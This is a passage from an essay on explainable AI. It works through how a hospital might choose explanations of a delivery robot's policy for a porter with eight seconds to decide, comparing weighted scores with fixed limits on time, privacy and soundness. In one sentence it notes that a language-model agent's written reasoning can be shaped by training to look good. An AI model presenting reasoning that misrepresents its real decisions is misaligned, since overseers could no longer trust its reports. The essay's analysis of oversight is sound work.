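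The number of inputs seems to matter a great deal to whether a readable policy can solve a task. In the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, fairly readable policies could solve Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none could solve Seaquest, which has 180. The hospital robot, with 20 inputs and three actions, looks more like Pong. Its two-line rule never waits, which loses at most 0.4 points at the crowded junction. Going round is worth 7 there, and waiting is worth only 7.4 even if someone is certain to leave in the next half second.

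A hospital in this position should train a readable policy first and use a network only if the measured loss is too great. This approach won't make everything readable, though. "More than three people" is easy to read, but the count comes from a camera and an image-recognition network, which may still mistake a reflection for a person. No 50-node policy can currently replace a language-model agent that reads free text, so the agent's owner has to rely on post hoc methods and on written reasoning, which training can shape to look good.

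### A choice with an eight-second limit

Suppose the hospital keeps the network. A porter has 8 seconds to receive and read an explanation before he must decide whether to take over, and he may not see patient records. The hospital can choose between three explanations:

| Explanation | Soundness | Time to receive and read | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 0.98 | 120 seconds | Not shown |
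| One-line reason | 0.80 | 4 seconds | Not shown |
| Similar past trips | 0.99 | 7 seconds | Shown |

The obvious way to choose is to score each option on every requirement, multiply by weights that reflect importance, and add up the results. Suppose the hospital gives soundness a weight of 0.7, speed 0.2 and privacy 0.1. It scores the three options 0, 1 and 0.9 for speed and 1, 1 and 0 for privacy:

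| Explanation | Soundness | Speed | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 0.7 × 0.98 | 0.2 × 0 | 0.1 × 1 | 0.786 |
| One-line reason | 0.7 × 0.80 | 0.2 × 1 | 0.1 × 1 | 0.860 |
| Similar past trips | 0.7 × 0.99 | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 | 0.873 |

The past trips score highest, although the porter isn't allowed to see them. With these weights, an extra 0.143 of soundness makes up for a complete loss of privacy. This conflict can easily arise in practice, since more accurate explanations sometimes leak more private information. The soundness scores also aren't strictly comparable. The tree's 0.98 is the share of decisions it matches, whereas a score for past trips has to measure whether those trips determined the choice.

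If the weight on privacy rose to 0.12 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the one-line reason would score 0.863 and the past trips 0.854. But the past trips would score higher again if the one-line reason's soundness turned out to be 0.70. Privacy would need more than half the total weight to guarantee that an explanation that shows records never scores higher than one that doesn't, whatever their other scores.

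The same problem arises with speed. With the original weights and a soundness of 0.69, the one-line reason would have a total score of 0.783, lower than the full tree's, even though the porter would finish reading the tree 112 seconds after the deadline.

The hospital can instead treat time and privacy as limits. The full tree fails on time and the past trips fail on privacy, so only the one-line reason remains, but it is wrong one time in five. If the hospital also requires a soundness of at least 0.85, that one fails too. A weighted total always ranks some explanation first, so it would never have shown the hospital that none was good enough.

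### When no explanation passes

The hospital could redesign the policy so that a short, readable rule controls the robot. The porter's message could then show which line of the rule applied, and that message would be sound as long as the display works. The hospital could also remove patients' details from the past trips and test whether the trips still account for the choice. Or it could give the porter more time by having the robot stop outside the ward. A few extra seconds would lose few points, but waiting 120 seconds for him to read the full tree would lose 24, more than the delivery earns.

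Restricting the robot's use may be quicker. Suppose the one-line reason is right 95 per cent of the time in open corridors and 35 per cent of the time just outside crowded wards, and a quarter of the porter's calls come from crowded wards. The average is 0.80, which is below the 0.85 limit, but the reason passes in open corridors. The hospital could let the robot work there and bar it from crowded wards, which would cause little disruption while the longer route is open. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend similar restrictions for their readable tree, including filters that block dangerous actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations. In one trial the tree ran the grid for the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 20 per cent above its limit.

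Another possibility is to give different users different explanations. With the same soundness limit of 0.85, the hospital's three explanations would serve some users well:

| User | Time available | May see patient records | Explanations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 8 seconds | No | None |
| Developer | Hours | No | Full tree |
| Accident investigator | Days | Yes | Full tree, similar past trips |

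This doesn't help the porter unless someone with more time takes over his decision. It also risks giving people conflicting accounts. If a short explanation contradicts a longer one, at least one of them is wrong, and the hospital should find out which before it shows either again. The least powerful person also shouldn't automatically get the least information. A patient who can't interpret a decision tree could have a doctor or an independent adviser examine it for her.

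The remaining option is to give no explanation and say so, for example with the message "No reliable reason available. Please drive the robot yourself." The porter then knows that he must rely on what he can see, which he wouldn't know from a blank screen. The hospital can test whether the message works better by comparing his takeovers with and without the one-line reason. In the war game, people sometimes predicted the agent better without explanations. But where a patient has a legal right to an explanation, admitting that there is none doesn't satisfy that right, and the hospital has to stop using the policy for that decision.

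### Which limits, and who sets them?

The drawback of fixed limits is that a tiny difference can decide whether an explanation passes. One that takes 8.1 seconds fails and one that takes 7.9 passes, even if the slower one is much more accurate. Measurements are also uncertain, and a soundness score from 100 test situations can easily be wrong by several points. The exact limit can also make a large difference, as it does for Ringer and Tokic's spacecraft trees. Of the sizes they list, the smallest tree that keeps at least 80 per cent of the network's return has 654 leaves, while the smallest that keeps at least 75 per cent has 32.

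Weighing requirements against each other makes sense when more of one can make up for less of another, and when the same person gains and loses. A porter might reasonably accept a slightly less complete message that he can read in half the time. Privacy doesn't meet the second condition, because information about past trips helps the porter while the patients bear the loss. Deadlines don't meet the first, because no amount of accuracy makes up for an explanation that comes too late.

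Weights are also easier to manipulate than fixed limits. A supplier that has already seen the scores can look for weights that make its own product win. An outsider will struggle to show that a weight should have been 0.6 instead of 0.7, but can use a stopwatch to check whether a product meets an eight-second limit.

So the hospital should use a few limits to rule options out, and weights to choose among those that remain. Farooq and Iqbal tested their drones roughly this way, with a separate threshold for each of 18 requirements. They took the safety thresholds from aviation standards instead of choosing them to suit their results. The chance of a collision had to be below 1 per cent, and they estimated it at 0.3 per cent. The system met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The two failures remained visible because they didn't average the results.

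Different people should set different limits. Porters and engineers can measure how much time is available. The law and the hospital's data protection officer determine who may see patient records. The people accountable for the consequences of a wrong explanation should set the limit on soundness together with patient representatives, based on what a wrong explanation could lead someone to do. The supplier should provide the measurements but not set the limits. Otherwise an important choice can be hidden in the settings, as in Liu and colleagues' training method, where one coefficient determines how much return to sacrifice for fidelity.

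The hospital should set the limits before anyone scores the options, though it may need to change one later if it turns out to be unrealistic. If the hospital lowers its soundness limit from 0.85 to 0.80 so that the one-line reason passes, it should record who agreed and tell the porters that one message in five will be wrong.
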